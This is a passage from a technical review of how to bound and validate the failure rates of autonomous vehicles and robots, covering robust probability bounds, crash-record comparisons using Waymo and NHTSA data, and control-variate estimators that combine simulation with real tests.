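In the example, the wider Gaussian is 0.08 standard deviations from the nominal one. A set of that radius has c ≈ 2.7, so every error above 1.8 standard deviations counts as a failure and the bound is 35 in 1,000. The second-order Wasserstein distance uses the root mean square of the movements instead of their average, which gives more weight to long movements. With a radius that just includes the wider Gaussian, this distance gives a bound of 4 in 1,000.

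Unlike the KL bound, the Wasserstein bound accounts for near misses. Two agents with the same nominal failure probability have the same KL bound, but the one with more near misses has a higher Wasserstein bound. To compute the Wasserstein bound, engineers therefore need to know how far each safe run was from failing, which may require searching for the smallest change in the disturbances that would have caused a failure.

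The bound falls slowly as the failure threshold moves further from the centre. If the agent failed only beyond 9 standard deviations, its nominal failure probability would be about 1 in 10¹⁹, but the first-order bound would still be 12 in 1,000. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) proves a similar result for nominal models with power-law tails. Far from the centre, the bound falls as a power of the threshold, and that power depends on how the analyst measures distance between models, not on how quickly the nominal tail falls.

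Combining Wasserstein distance with KL divergence can reduce over-conservatism. In an example from the planning paper *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026), a Wasserstein set raised the probability of an extreme event from 1 to 8.5 percent. Adding a KL term to the distance limited the increase to 4.79 percent.

### Sets built for rare events

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, restrict how large the ratio r = Q/P can become. KL divergence limits only the average of ln(r), but they limit the averages of its powers, which Rényi divergences measure. For any α above 1,

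q ≤ p^(1 − 1/α) · (E_P[r^α])^(1/α)

With α = 2, the bound is about √p even when r is usually close to 1. In the example, the bound is 1.9 in 1,000, no better than the KL bound. A larger α brings the first factor closer to p but increases the second, so engineers use the α that gives the lowest bound. If the powers of r have averages no larger than those for the 10 percent wider Gaussian, α ≈ 5.6 gives the lowest bound, about 40 in a million, which is 12 times the nominal rate.

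Engineers define a set by specifying how often r may exceed each level under the nominal model. Birrell and colleagues treat each choice as a different stress test. They fitted a gamma distribution to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries and calculated an average failure rate of 0.00153 per charge cycle. Over a set that allows early failures to follow a heavier power law, the rate was at most 0.00194, or 27 percent higher. The increase is small, but an average failure rate is much less sensitive to the tail than the probability of a one-in-a-million event. They found that KL bounds are usually tighter for common events and Rényi bounds for rare ones, and they recommend calculating both and using the lower.

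Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, use no distance from a nominal model. They assume that beyond some value a, the probability density falls ever more gently, as it does in nearly all standard distributions. The density curve is then convex and can't drop below its tangent line at a. Let B be the probability of exceeding a, f the density at a, and s the steepness there. If the tangent reaches zero before the failure threshold, then

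bound = B − f²/(2s)

The subtracted term is the area of the triangle under the tangent. At least that much probability must lie on the safe side of the threshold, and all the rest could lie beyond it.

If engineers know that the errors are Gaussian up to 3 standard deviations, B is 1,350 in a million, the triangle is 740, and the bound is 610. If they know the density up to 4 standard deviations, the bound falls to 15 in a million, but only 32 errors in a million are large enough to help estimate the density there. In practice, they have to estimate B, f and s and use confidence limits for each.

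Bai and colleagues tested the method on samples of 500 values from three distributions. They bounded the probability of a value falling between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, which is 5 in 1,000. When they assumed convexity, the upper limits averaged 3 to 7 times the true value, compared with 14 to 21 times without any assumption about shape. Nearly all the limits were above the true value. The researchers also fitted a generalised Pareto tail, which gave much tighter limits. In one test closer to the middle of the distribution, only 65 percent of its nominal 95 percent limits were above the true value. At the 99th percentile, 97 to 99 percent were, and the limits were only about 1.7 times the true value. The experiment therefore shows that convexity is the safer assumption, but not that the Pareto fit gets worse further out. It also doesn't test probabilities near one in a million.

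*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) studies the average size of the worst losses instead of the probability of exceeding a threshold. With a Wasserstein set, the worst-case average grows much faster than the nominal one as the losses become rarer. Sets based on some common divergences also inflate the average. For a Gaussian and the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between r and 1, the inflation approaches a factor of √2. If all extreme errors were √2 times as large, the example agent would fail about 730 times per million instead of 3.4.

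Deo proposes "rate-preserving" sets that avoid this inflation. Engineers estimate the tail at a level where they still have data and extend it outwards using extreme value theory. They centre the set on this extended model and use a divergence that penalises large values of r so heavily that no model with a heavier tail can be in the set. Deo proves that if the real tail keeps the same regular form beyond the data, the worst-case loss grows at the same rate as the real one for a range of radii. Because the growth rate doesn't depend on the radius, the result relies mainly on the extended tail and would be wrong if the tail index were wrong.

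The table compares the bounds for the sensor example. The KL, Rényi and Wasserstein sets are just large enough to include the 10 percent wider Gaussian.

| Set of models | Highest failure rate, per million |
|---|---|
| Gaussians with a standard deviation up to 10% larger | 21 |
| Rényi-type set | 40 |
| KL divergence | 1,800 |
| Second-order Wasserstein distance | 4,000 |
| First-order Wasserstein distance | 35,000 |
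| Convex tail, density known up to 4 standard deviations | 15 |
| Convex tail, density known up to 3 standard deviations | 610 |

### One set for the trajectory or one for each step

When an agent faces many disturbances, engineers can define one set around the distribution of whole trajectories or a separate set around the distribution at each step. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses one set to account for the difference between simulated and real trajectories. In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025), a hypothetical adversary chooses the disturbance distribution at each step from a Wasserstein set.

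The KL divergence of a trajectory is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given everything that happened before. Small errors at each step therefore add up to a large distance. In the earlier example of 200 summed sensor errors, a constant bias of one twentieth of a standard deviation raised the failure rate from 3.4 to 74 per million. This bias adds a divergence of only 0.00125 per step, which comes to 0.25 over the trajectory.

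This bias is close to the worst case if the errors stay independent and each step's divergence is at most 0.00125. A single set around the trajectory needs a radius of 0.25 to include the same bias, and its bound is 31,000 per million. This bound is higher because the set also includes models with dependence between steps, such as those in which most runs are normal but, in a few, all the errors push the same way.

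Some of these models are realistic. Suppose that 1 run in 1,100 has a faulty sensor with a constant bias of 0.32 standard deviations. About half of those runs fail, so the failure rate is roughly 460 per million. The trajectory's divergence is below 0.0097, so even a small trajectory set includes this model. Separate sets with a radius of 0.0097 at each step exclude it, because late in a faulty run the earlier errors have made the bias apparent, and the distribution of the next error has a divergence of about 0.05. Sets for each step can therefore leave out persistent problems, such as a reckless driver or a pedestrian whom the perception system never detects, unless the radius is large.

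### Choosing the radius

With enough data, engineers can choose a radius for which the set contains the real distribution with a stated confidence. *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) sets its Wasserstein radius this way, using the number of samples and the confidence level. Another common approach is to make the radius large enough to cover the biggest change that seems plausible. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2024) criticises this as a rule of thumb and instead bases the radius on how accurately the model predicts other road users' behaviour.

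If the real errors are Gaussian, a KL radius of about 3/n around a Gaussian fitted to n independent errors includes the real distribution with 95 percent confidence. This radius happens to match the earlier 3/n limit on the failure probability, which assumes nothing about the distribution. The table compares three upper limits for the sensor example, in failures per million.

| Independent errors | No model, all errors below threshold | KL set around the fitted Gaussian | Interval for the Gaussian's parameters |
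|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 700 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 120 | 4.6 |

The KL set loses most of the benefit of assuming a Gaussian because it also includes models of every other shape. With 1,000 errors, its limit on the failure rate is only about four times lower than the limit that uses no model. Showing that the agent fails at most 10 times per million would require a radius of about 4 in a million, and therefore roughly 700,000 errors. Without a model, 300,000 errors below the threshold would be enough.

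A radius estimated from data mainly reflects how well the model fits ordinary disturbances. Birrell and colleagues resampled the 124 battery lifetimes, fitted a smooth curve to each resample, and averaged the curves' KL divergences from the gamma model to get a radius of 0.074. They acknowledge that none of the estimation methods they cite seems rigorously valid for such data. Resampling adds no information about the early tail, so the tail's shape comes from the chosen stress test.

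The radius can then be large enough for the bulk of the distribution but not for the tail. The Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a KL divergence of only 0.047 from a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. But for every α above 1, the average of r^α is infinite, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tail. No Rényi set around the Gaussian therefore includes this t distribution, however large its radius. Under the t distribution, the agent fails 1,070 times per million, far above the Rényi bound of 40. That bound is low because the set excludes such tails, and data from the middle of the distribution can't justify excluding them.

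Engineers can also report the largest radius at which the agent still meets its failure-rate target, so they don't have to choose one. Readers can then compare that radius with the divergence of specific alternatives, such as the wider Gaussian or the faulty sensor.

### Vehicles and robots

Vehicle and robotics researchers often use ambiguity sets to design controllers rather than to estimate failure rates. *U-OBCA* (2026), a collision-avoidance method, requires a vehicle's path to meet its safety limit for every noise distribution in a Wasserstein set. It converts this requirement into an ordinary constraint that a planner can solve.

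For a KL set, a limit on the worst-case failure rate converts to a stricter limit under the nominal model. With a radius of 0.0097, guaranteeing at most 1 failure in 1,000 across the set requires a nominal rate of about 1 in 44 million. The example agent would have to tolerate errors up to about 5.5 standard deviations instead of 4.5. That may be a practical design margin, even though 1 in 1,000 is a poor result to report to a regulator.

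Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, bound a robot's failure probability without comparing probability distributions. They studied a Segway that steers itself to a goal while avoiding obstacles. Their method searches a simulator for the situation with the smallest safety margin. If that margin is at least ε, and the real path stays within a distance ε of the simulated one with probability at least 1 − λ, then the real robot fails with probability at most λ. The bound holds for any disturbance that keeps the robot within ε, but λ has to be estimated from real runs. By the 3/n limit, showing that λ is at most 10 in a million would take about 300,000 runs in which the robot never deviates by more than ε.

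### Whether the bounds are too loose

The worst model is often implausible. In the KL example, its probability density jumps by a factor of about 540 at exactly 4.5 standard deviations, because that is where this agent fails. For an agent that fails at 4.4, the jump would be at 4.4. But there is no reason to expect the distribution of sensor errors to depend on an agent's failure threshold.

Separate worst cases can also come from different disturbance models. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) notes this in controller design, where the worst distribution for the cost may differ from the worst one for the safety constraint. If engineers bound the crash rates for cut-ins and for hard braking separately and add the bounds, the total may be higher than the combined crash rate under any single model in the set.

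Defenders of these bounds can reply that the data alone allow even higher failure rates. A 10 percent error in the standard deviation is typical with 50 observations. At that sample size the 3/n limit is 60,000 per million, so even the first-order Wasserstein bound of 35,000 is tighter. Models that look ordinary, such as the t distribution and the faulty sensor, can also have failure rates hundreds of times the nominal one.

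The 3/n limit helps separate the two kinds of looseness. If a bound is above 3/n, it is looser than it needs to be, given the data, and the engineers should use a smaller set of models or report 3/n instead. A bound below 3/n depends on assumptions, which they should state and defend. For example, if assuming a convex tail lowers the bound a lot, recordings that test convexity near the threshold may be more useful than further simulation.

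Bai and colleagues recommend a fitted Pareto tail for people who mainly want the order of magnitude, and their own method for those who need a limit that is reliably high enough. Neither kind of limit is suitable for ranking two versions of an agent if engineers calculate it separately for each version, because the two limits may come from different models. They should instead calculate the largest difference between the two versions' failure rates under any one model in the set.

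## Comparing predictions with crash and disengagement records

A bound on the failure rate holds only if the chosen set of models contains the real distribution of disturbances. Driving on public roads tests a prediction without that assumption, because real traffic supplies the disturbances. If a simulation predicts 3 crashes per million miles and the agent then has 30 crashes in 5 million miles rather than the predicted 15, the prediction was almost certainly too low.

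The test is fair only if the prediction and the count refer to the same thing. Engineers should therefore:

1. keep the software version fixed, since an update halfway through would mix two failure rates
2. fix the roads, hours and weather in which the agent drives, and simulate the same mixture
3. define a failure so that the simulator and the field records count the same events
4. write down the predicted rate and its uncertainty before the driving starts, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the result
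5. count failures and miles, and compare the types of crash as well as the total

Existing records rarely meet these conditions because regulators and companies collect the data for other purposes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even accurate monitoring data do not automatically support comparisons. It proposes an "evaluation contract" that states the outcome, the exposure, the operating conditions and the basis of comparison before anyone interprets the data.

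### How many miles a comparison needs

The table gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of crashes, assuming the count follows a Poisson distribution. Dividing by the miles driven gives the interval for the rate.

| Crashes observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

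When an agent has had no crashes, engineers usually want only an upper limit on its crash rate. If the rate is λ per mile, the chance of no crash in M miles is exp(−λM), which falls to about 5 percent when λ = 3/M. This is the 3/n limit with miles in place of encounters.

Suppose the predicted rate is 3 crashes per million miles and the engineers want to know whether the real rate is 6. Over 5 million miles, they would expect 15 crashes at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. If they reject the prediction at 23 or more crashes, they have a 3 percent chance of rejecting a correct prediction and an 8 percent chance of missing the doubled rate. With 1 million miles, a similarly strict test would detect the doubling 39 percent of the time.

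The required distance is inversely proportional to the rate, so distinguishing 0.03 crashes per million miles from 0.06 takes 500 million miles. The prediction is also uncertain. If limited data make it uncertain by a factor of 2.6 in each direction, as in the earlier sensor example, a real rate of 6 would not contradict a prediction of 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made this argument famous. US drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/M limit, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

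*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts that researchers had made a similar argument about civil aviation in the 1990s. They concluded that confidence in very low failure rates must come partly from sources other than accident-free operation. Replies to the mileage argument for cars used conservative Bayesian inference to combine such prior evidence with the miles driven.

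Fleets are much larger now. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but the company says it is still too little for a statistically significant result on deaths. The total also combines every software version. Injury crashes are common enough to test a single version. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 22 million miles, and the fleet covers millions of miles a week.

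### What crash records leave out

The main federal source of crash records is the reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires from companies with automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Since June 2025, companies must report a crash if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, property damage above a set threshold, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. NHTSA has proposed collecting these reports for another three years, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the proposal.

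NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. Companies can also ask the agency to keep three facts confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. Anyone checking a prediction needs all three. NHTSA also warns that several reports may describe the same crash and that early reports may be incomplete.

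The definition of a crash can change the count severalfold. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, removed duplicates and events that were not crashes from the 2021 to 2024 reports (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Its researchers then had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 159 of these to the police. An accurate simulator that counts every contact will therefore seem far too pessimistic when compared with police-reportable crashes.

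*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven cars, given that a crash occurred, so it doesn't need mileage data. Researchers could use the same approach to check a simulator's predicted mix against crash records from companies that don't disclose their mileage, but this wouldn't test the predicted total crash rate.

Police reports cover human drivers on a much larger scale. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes two national databases. One covers about 32,000 fatal crashes a year, and the other samples about 51,000 of the roughly 6.1 million crashes of all severities. Both rely on interviews and inspections after the crash and contain no recordings of how the vehicles moved, so they can show how often a type of crash happens but not whether a simulated crash develops like a real one. They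 also miss unreported crashes, which Waymo, citing NHTSA, puts at 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes.

Rates from police data can also count either crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, about 5.9 million reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which makes 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A simulated crash rate for one agent counts how often that vehicle crashes, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the right comparison. The human rates in the Autoware tests by Sun and colleagues (1.86 per million miles) and Liu and colleagues (3.00) resemble the crash rate and the crashed-vehicle rate respectively, so they may differ partly because they count different things.

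### Why disengagements are a poor substitute for crashes

A disengagement occurs when a car leaves automated mode, usually because the test driver takes over. For years, companies testing in California reported disengagements and test mileage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and people used the figures to rank companies. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so they seem useful when a company has driven too few miles to estimate its crash rate.

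Most disengagements would not have led to crashes. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what would have happened after disengagements in the Phoenix area and found no contact in more than 99.9 percent of cases. Suppose version A of an agent has 1,000 disengagements per million miles, one of which would have become a crash, and version B has 500, two of which would have become crashes. B disengages half as often as A but would crash twice as often without a test driver.

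The disengagement rate also depends on how cautious the test drivers are and where the company sends them. A driver who fails to notice a hazard records no disengagement, so the count can miss the most dangerous errors. Schwall and colleagues understood California's definition of a disengagement to cover only certain safety-relevant events, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

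The department dropped disengagement reports in 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. The new requirement excludes most harmless takeovers, but it may also exclude cases where the software works as designed but makes a bad decision.

### Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

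Test drivers prevent some crashes, so the crash rate with a driver on board is lower than the rate without one. Schwall and colleagues corrected for this with counterfactual simulation, which estimates the outcome if the driver had not intervened:

1. They started each simulation from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, using the recorded sensor data and the software version that was running at the time.
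2. They checked whether the simulated car would overlap with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of human collision avoidance, which brakes or swerves after a response time.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speeds and the angle of impact.

The study covers 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them in 2019 and 2020. It counts 47 contacts, of which 20 happened on the road and 27 only in simulation. Two of the real contacts would have been more severe if the test driver had not taken over, so the study records their simulated outcomes instead. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to deploy an airbag were simulated. The actual contacts alone give a rate of about 3 per million miles, while all 47 give about 7.7. More than half of the estimated rate depends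 on simulated outcomes, some of which depend on the model of human behaviour.

In one case, a car approached on the wrong side of the road at night. The simulated Waymo vehicle braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was impaired or very tired and would not react. If they had assumed an attentive driver, the simulation might not have ended in a collision.

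Step 3 can also make the rate too low. The behaviour model applies only when the recorded path leads to an overlap, so it can remove a contact but not add one. It also always gives the same response to the same situation. Suppose 1,000 takeovers each leave a 1 percent chance of a crash, because 1 in 100 drivers would be looking away. With an attentive simulated driver, the estimate is zero crashes, but the expected number is ten. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that distraction could turn some of their safe outcomes into collisions, and suggest assigning a probability to each outcome instead.

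These simulations start from real events and last only a few seconds, which leaves less room for error than simulating a whole trip. But the modelled human reactions still need supporting evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how people would have reacted to the car as critical to whether a simulated event becomes a collision. It also describes track tests that check whether the simulated car brakes like the real one.

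Counterfactual results can be more useful for finding gaps in testing than for estimating rates. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a review that checked whether the company's test scenarios already covered the simulated collisions after takeovers. The scenarios covered most of the collisions in which the Waymo car had to respond to someone else's action. The paper also describes a software release that had more simulated contacts than its predecessor even though it behaved more cautiously, slowing down where the earlier version had passed close by.

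### Waymo's crash rates and what they can test

The company's latest figures compare its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

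The first row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even so, the upper limit of the Poisson interval for 3 events is about 0.03 per million miles, less than a sixth of the benchmark. The human injury rate includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. Waymo also weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

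IIHS reached a similar conclusion independently, although it relied on the company's mileage. It found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, 68 percent fewer than human drivers had. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers.

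This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers in these places, but it does not show that any simulator predicted their crash rate correctly. A simulator could have predicted 0.067 or 3 injury crashes per million miles and, in either case, predicted that the cars are safer than human drivers, even though the first rate is ten times too low and the second is more than four times too high.

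Comparing crashes by type is a stricter test than comparing totals, because a simulator could match the total and still be wrong about how the cars crash. Traffic models calibrated only to human crash totals would have the same weakness. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Waymo's rate is 48 percent lower than the human rate for rear-end collisions and 96 percent lower for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

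### Few published comparisons

Published comparisons between a predicted and an observed crash rate are very rare, and none appears to meet all five conditions for a fair test. Chen and colleagues come closest with the power-law traffic described earlier. The simulated automated vehicles crashed at a rate close to the reference rates for real ones and, as in real traffic, less often than the simulated human drivers. But the simulated automated vehicles draw their accelerations from a fitted curve, so the comparison tests that curve rather than any company's driving software. The reference rates were also known in advance. The two Autoware estimates have no road record to compare with.

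Waymo's counterfactual estimate of 7.7 contacts per million miles implies 0.5 contacts in the 65,000 driverless miles of its 2020 study, and one occurred. The estimate is compatible with that record, but so is any rate from 0.4 to 86 contacts per million miles.

The second check uses crashes in which an airbag deploys. The eight actual and simulated events in the 2020 study give a rate of 1.3 crashes per million miles, with a Poisson interval of 0.6 to 2.6. The driverless cars' rate in Phoenix is now 0.30 per million miles. Either the counterfactual method was too pessimistic, or years of updates have made the cars safer, or both. Using the same software version for both rates would have ruled out updates as an explanation. The company says its crash data help to validate its release process after deployment, but it publicly compares those data with human drivers' crash rates, not with an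 earlier prediction.

### Failures outside the traffic model

Field operation can also reveal disturbances missing from the model. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights in a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm. There were so many requests at once that the answers were delayed.

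A traffic model might treat signal outages as rare, separate events and assume that each car's request for help is answered promptly. These assumptions would be accurate on an ordinary day but wrong in a power cut, which affects the signals, the traffic and the waiting time for help together. A power cut also violates the Poisson assumption that failures are independent, so the usual confidence interval is too narrow. A count of collisions would miss these failures if the stalled cars didn't hit anything.

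In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A simulation that ends at the first contact cannot reproduce the dragging. Schwall and colleagues modelled only the first impact, noting that in 99 percent of police-reported collisions between vehicles in the area, there is either a single impact or the later ones are no more severe. That figure describes human-driven cars and doesn't measure how an automated system behaves after an impact.

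### Whether validating a simulator is easier than validating the agent

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than its figure for human drivers. Testing that directly would take about 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again after each software change. The paper argued that simulation doesn't avoid this problem.

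A simulator that gives the correct crash rate for one driving policy may be wrong about a new one. On rare occasions, the new policy might make a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulated drivers may not be confused, because nobody had seen such a manoeuvre when the driver model was built, and the simulator would then underestimate the crash rate. Confirming the simulator's prediction for the new policy could therefore take as much real driving as testing that policy directly.

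A simulator that correctly predicts one policy's crash rate may not do so for another, but its success can still be evidence that it will. If it correctly predicts the crash rates of several versions that drive differently, a large error for the next, similar version becomes less likely. This evidence is weaker for rare manoeuvres, since even a small update can introduce one.

Engineers can also check events that are more common than crashes. If other drivers brake hard in response to the agent 3,000 times per million miles, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 5,000 miles, compared with 5 million for a crash rate of 3 per million. A policy that confuses people should cause unexpected braking long before it causes a death. The check would miss a manoeuvre that occurs only once in millions of miles, and it doesn't measure how often hard braking ends in a crash. Running the same test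 in simulation and on a track can reveal other errors, which engineers can correct statistically.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed formal driving rules that require the car to keep distances that are safe as long as other road users stay within stated limits, such as a maximum braking rate. This removes the need to know how often people brake hard, but someone still has to show that real drivers stay within the limits and that the car perceives those drivers correctly.

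### What regulators require

California's rules of April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy cars commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For heavy vehicles, each phase requires 500,000 miles. By the 3/M limit, 50,000 miles without a crash rule out only rates above 60 per million, about 18 times the national rate for human drivers. Meeting the mileage requirement therefore can't show that a car is safe enough, and companies need other evidence.

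That evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The California DMV does not prescribe a single standard for safety cases because it believes no overarching standard exists. Manufacturers must explain how they validated their systems and how the evidence supports the case, but they need not submit all of the evidence, so they can withhold the data used to validate a simulator. The new rules also require reports on mileage, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The department could compare these reports with simulated rates if companies disclosed those rates.

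The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers that rely on simulation to assess the credibility of their tools. They must document the tools' purpose, limits and input data, check that the software calculates correctly, compare its results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty. Track tests can show that a simulated car brakes and steers like the real one, but not how often other drivers will cut in front of the car.

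## Correcting simulation with paired real tests

Engineers can use physical tests to correct simulation results as well as to check the simulator. They run the same cases in reality and in simulation, measure the average difference between the results, and use it to correct a much larger set of simulations. Suppose a robot drops its object in 12 percent of 200 real trials but in 9 percent of the simulations of those trials. The simulated failure rate is then 3 percentage points too low. If the robot fails in 8 percent of 10,000 further simulations, the corrected estimate is 11 percent.

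### The estimator and its best weight

Let F be the result of a real test and G the result of simulating the same case. Each can be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, or a measurement such as the smallest distance to another car. Engineers have n pairs and k additional simulations. They estimate the real average as

μ̂ = average F − β · (average G over the pairs − average G over the additional simulations)

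If the real tests include unusually hard cases, the simulated results for those cases will also tend to be worse than in the large sample. The term in brackets measures this difference, and β determines how much of it to subtract. Statisticians call G a control variate. If the pairs and the additional simulations come from the same distribution of cases, the term in brackets averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β, even if the simulator is poor.

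The simulator's quality affects the variance:

Var(μ̂) = [Var(F) − 2β · Cov(F, G) + β² · Var(G)]/n + β² · Var(G)/k

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

β* = k/(n + k) · Cov(F, G)/Var(G)

Var(μ̂) = [Var(F)/n] · [1 − ρ² · k/(n + k)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. When there are many more additional simulations than pairs, k/(n + k) approaches 1 and the variance is multiplied by about 1 − ρ². For a correlation of 0.8 this factor is 0.36, so 360 pairs give as precise an estimate as 1,000 real tests alone, which is 64 percent fewer real tests. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of real tests needed by only 25 percent. If the correlation is 0.8 but there are only as many additional simulations as pairs, the variance falls by 32 percent.

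### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, presented a closely related method for combining a few measured outcomes with many machine-learning predictions. In testing, the simulator supplies the predictions:

μ̂ = average G over the additional simulations + average (F − G) over the pairs

This is the control-variate estimator with β = 1, and it gives the 11 percent in the robot example. The method requires no assumptions about how the predictions are made. Survey statisticians call the formula the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*.

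A weight of 1 can make the estimate worse. With ample simulation, the estimate's variance is Var(F − G)/n, compared with Var(F)/n from the real tests alone. If F and G have equal variances, the correction reduces the variance only if their correlation is above 0.5.

A later version, PPI++, estimates the best weight from the pairs. Mani and colleagues show that a small sample gives a poor estimate of the weight, which makes the final estimate less accurate. For Gaussian data and unlimited predictions, PPI++ with n pairs improves on the real results alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.07 for 200. Using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the interval also makes the interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled cases and a correlation of 0.81, these intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less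 often than intervals from the labels alone. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the pairs in half, estimating the weight on each half and applying it to the other.

### Savings in driving and robotics

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to a car and a four-legged robot. For the car, they used a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and compared the closest distance to another vehicle in the real and simulated drives. For the robot, they compared how much its speed differed from the commanded speed over two seconds.

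Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference in a system called SureSim, described in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They tested two control programs on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and similar objects, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. One was a diffusion policy trained only to pick up a tomato, and the other was π₀, a general-purpose model fine-tuned on seven objects.

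| Test | Pairs | Additional simulations | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, closest distance | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, speed error | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Arm with diffusion policy | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| Arm with π₀, four starting positions | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm with π₀, three easier positions | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | None |

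The car's high correlation is partly due to the set-up, because the simulator rebuilt each scene from the real drive and the same driving software controlled both the real and simulated cars. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.995 would save 99 percent of the real tests, so the number of simulations limited the saving.

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 pairs. They say that matching the result without simulation would take 38 percent more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the 50 training pairs. Overall, the variance fell by only 6 percent, about the same reduction as running 6 percent more tests.

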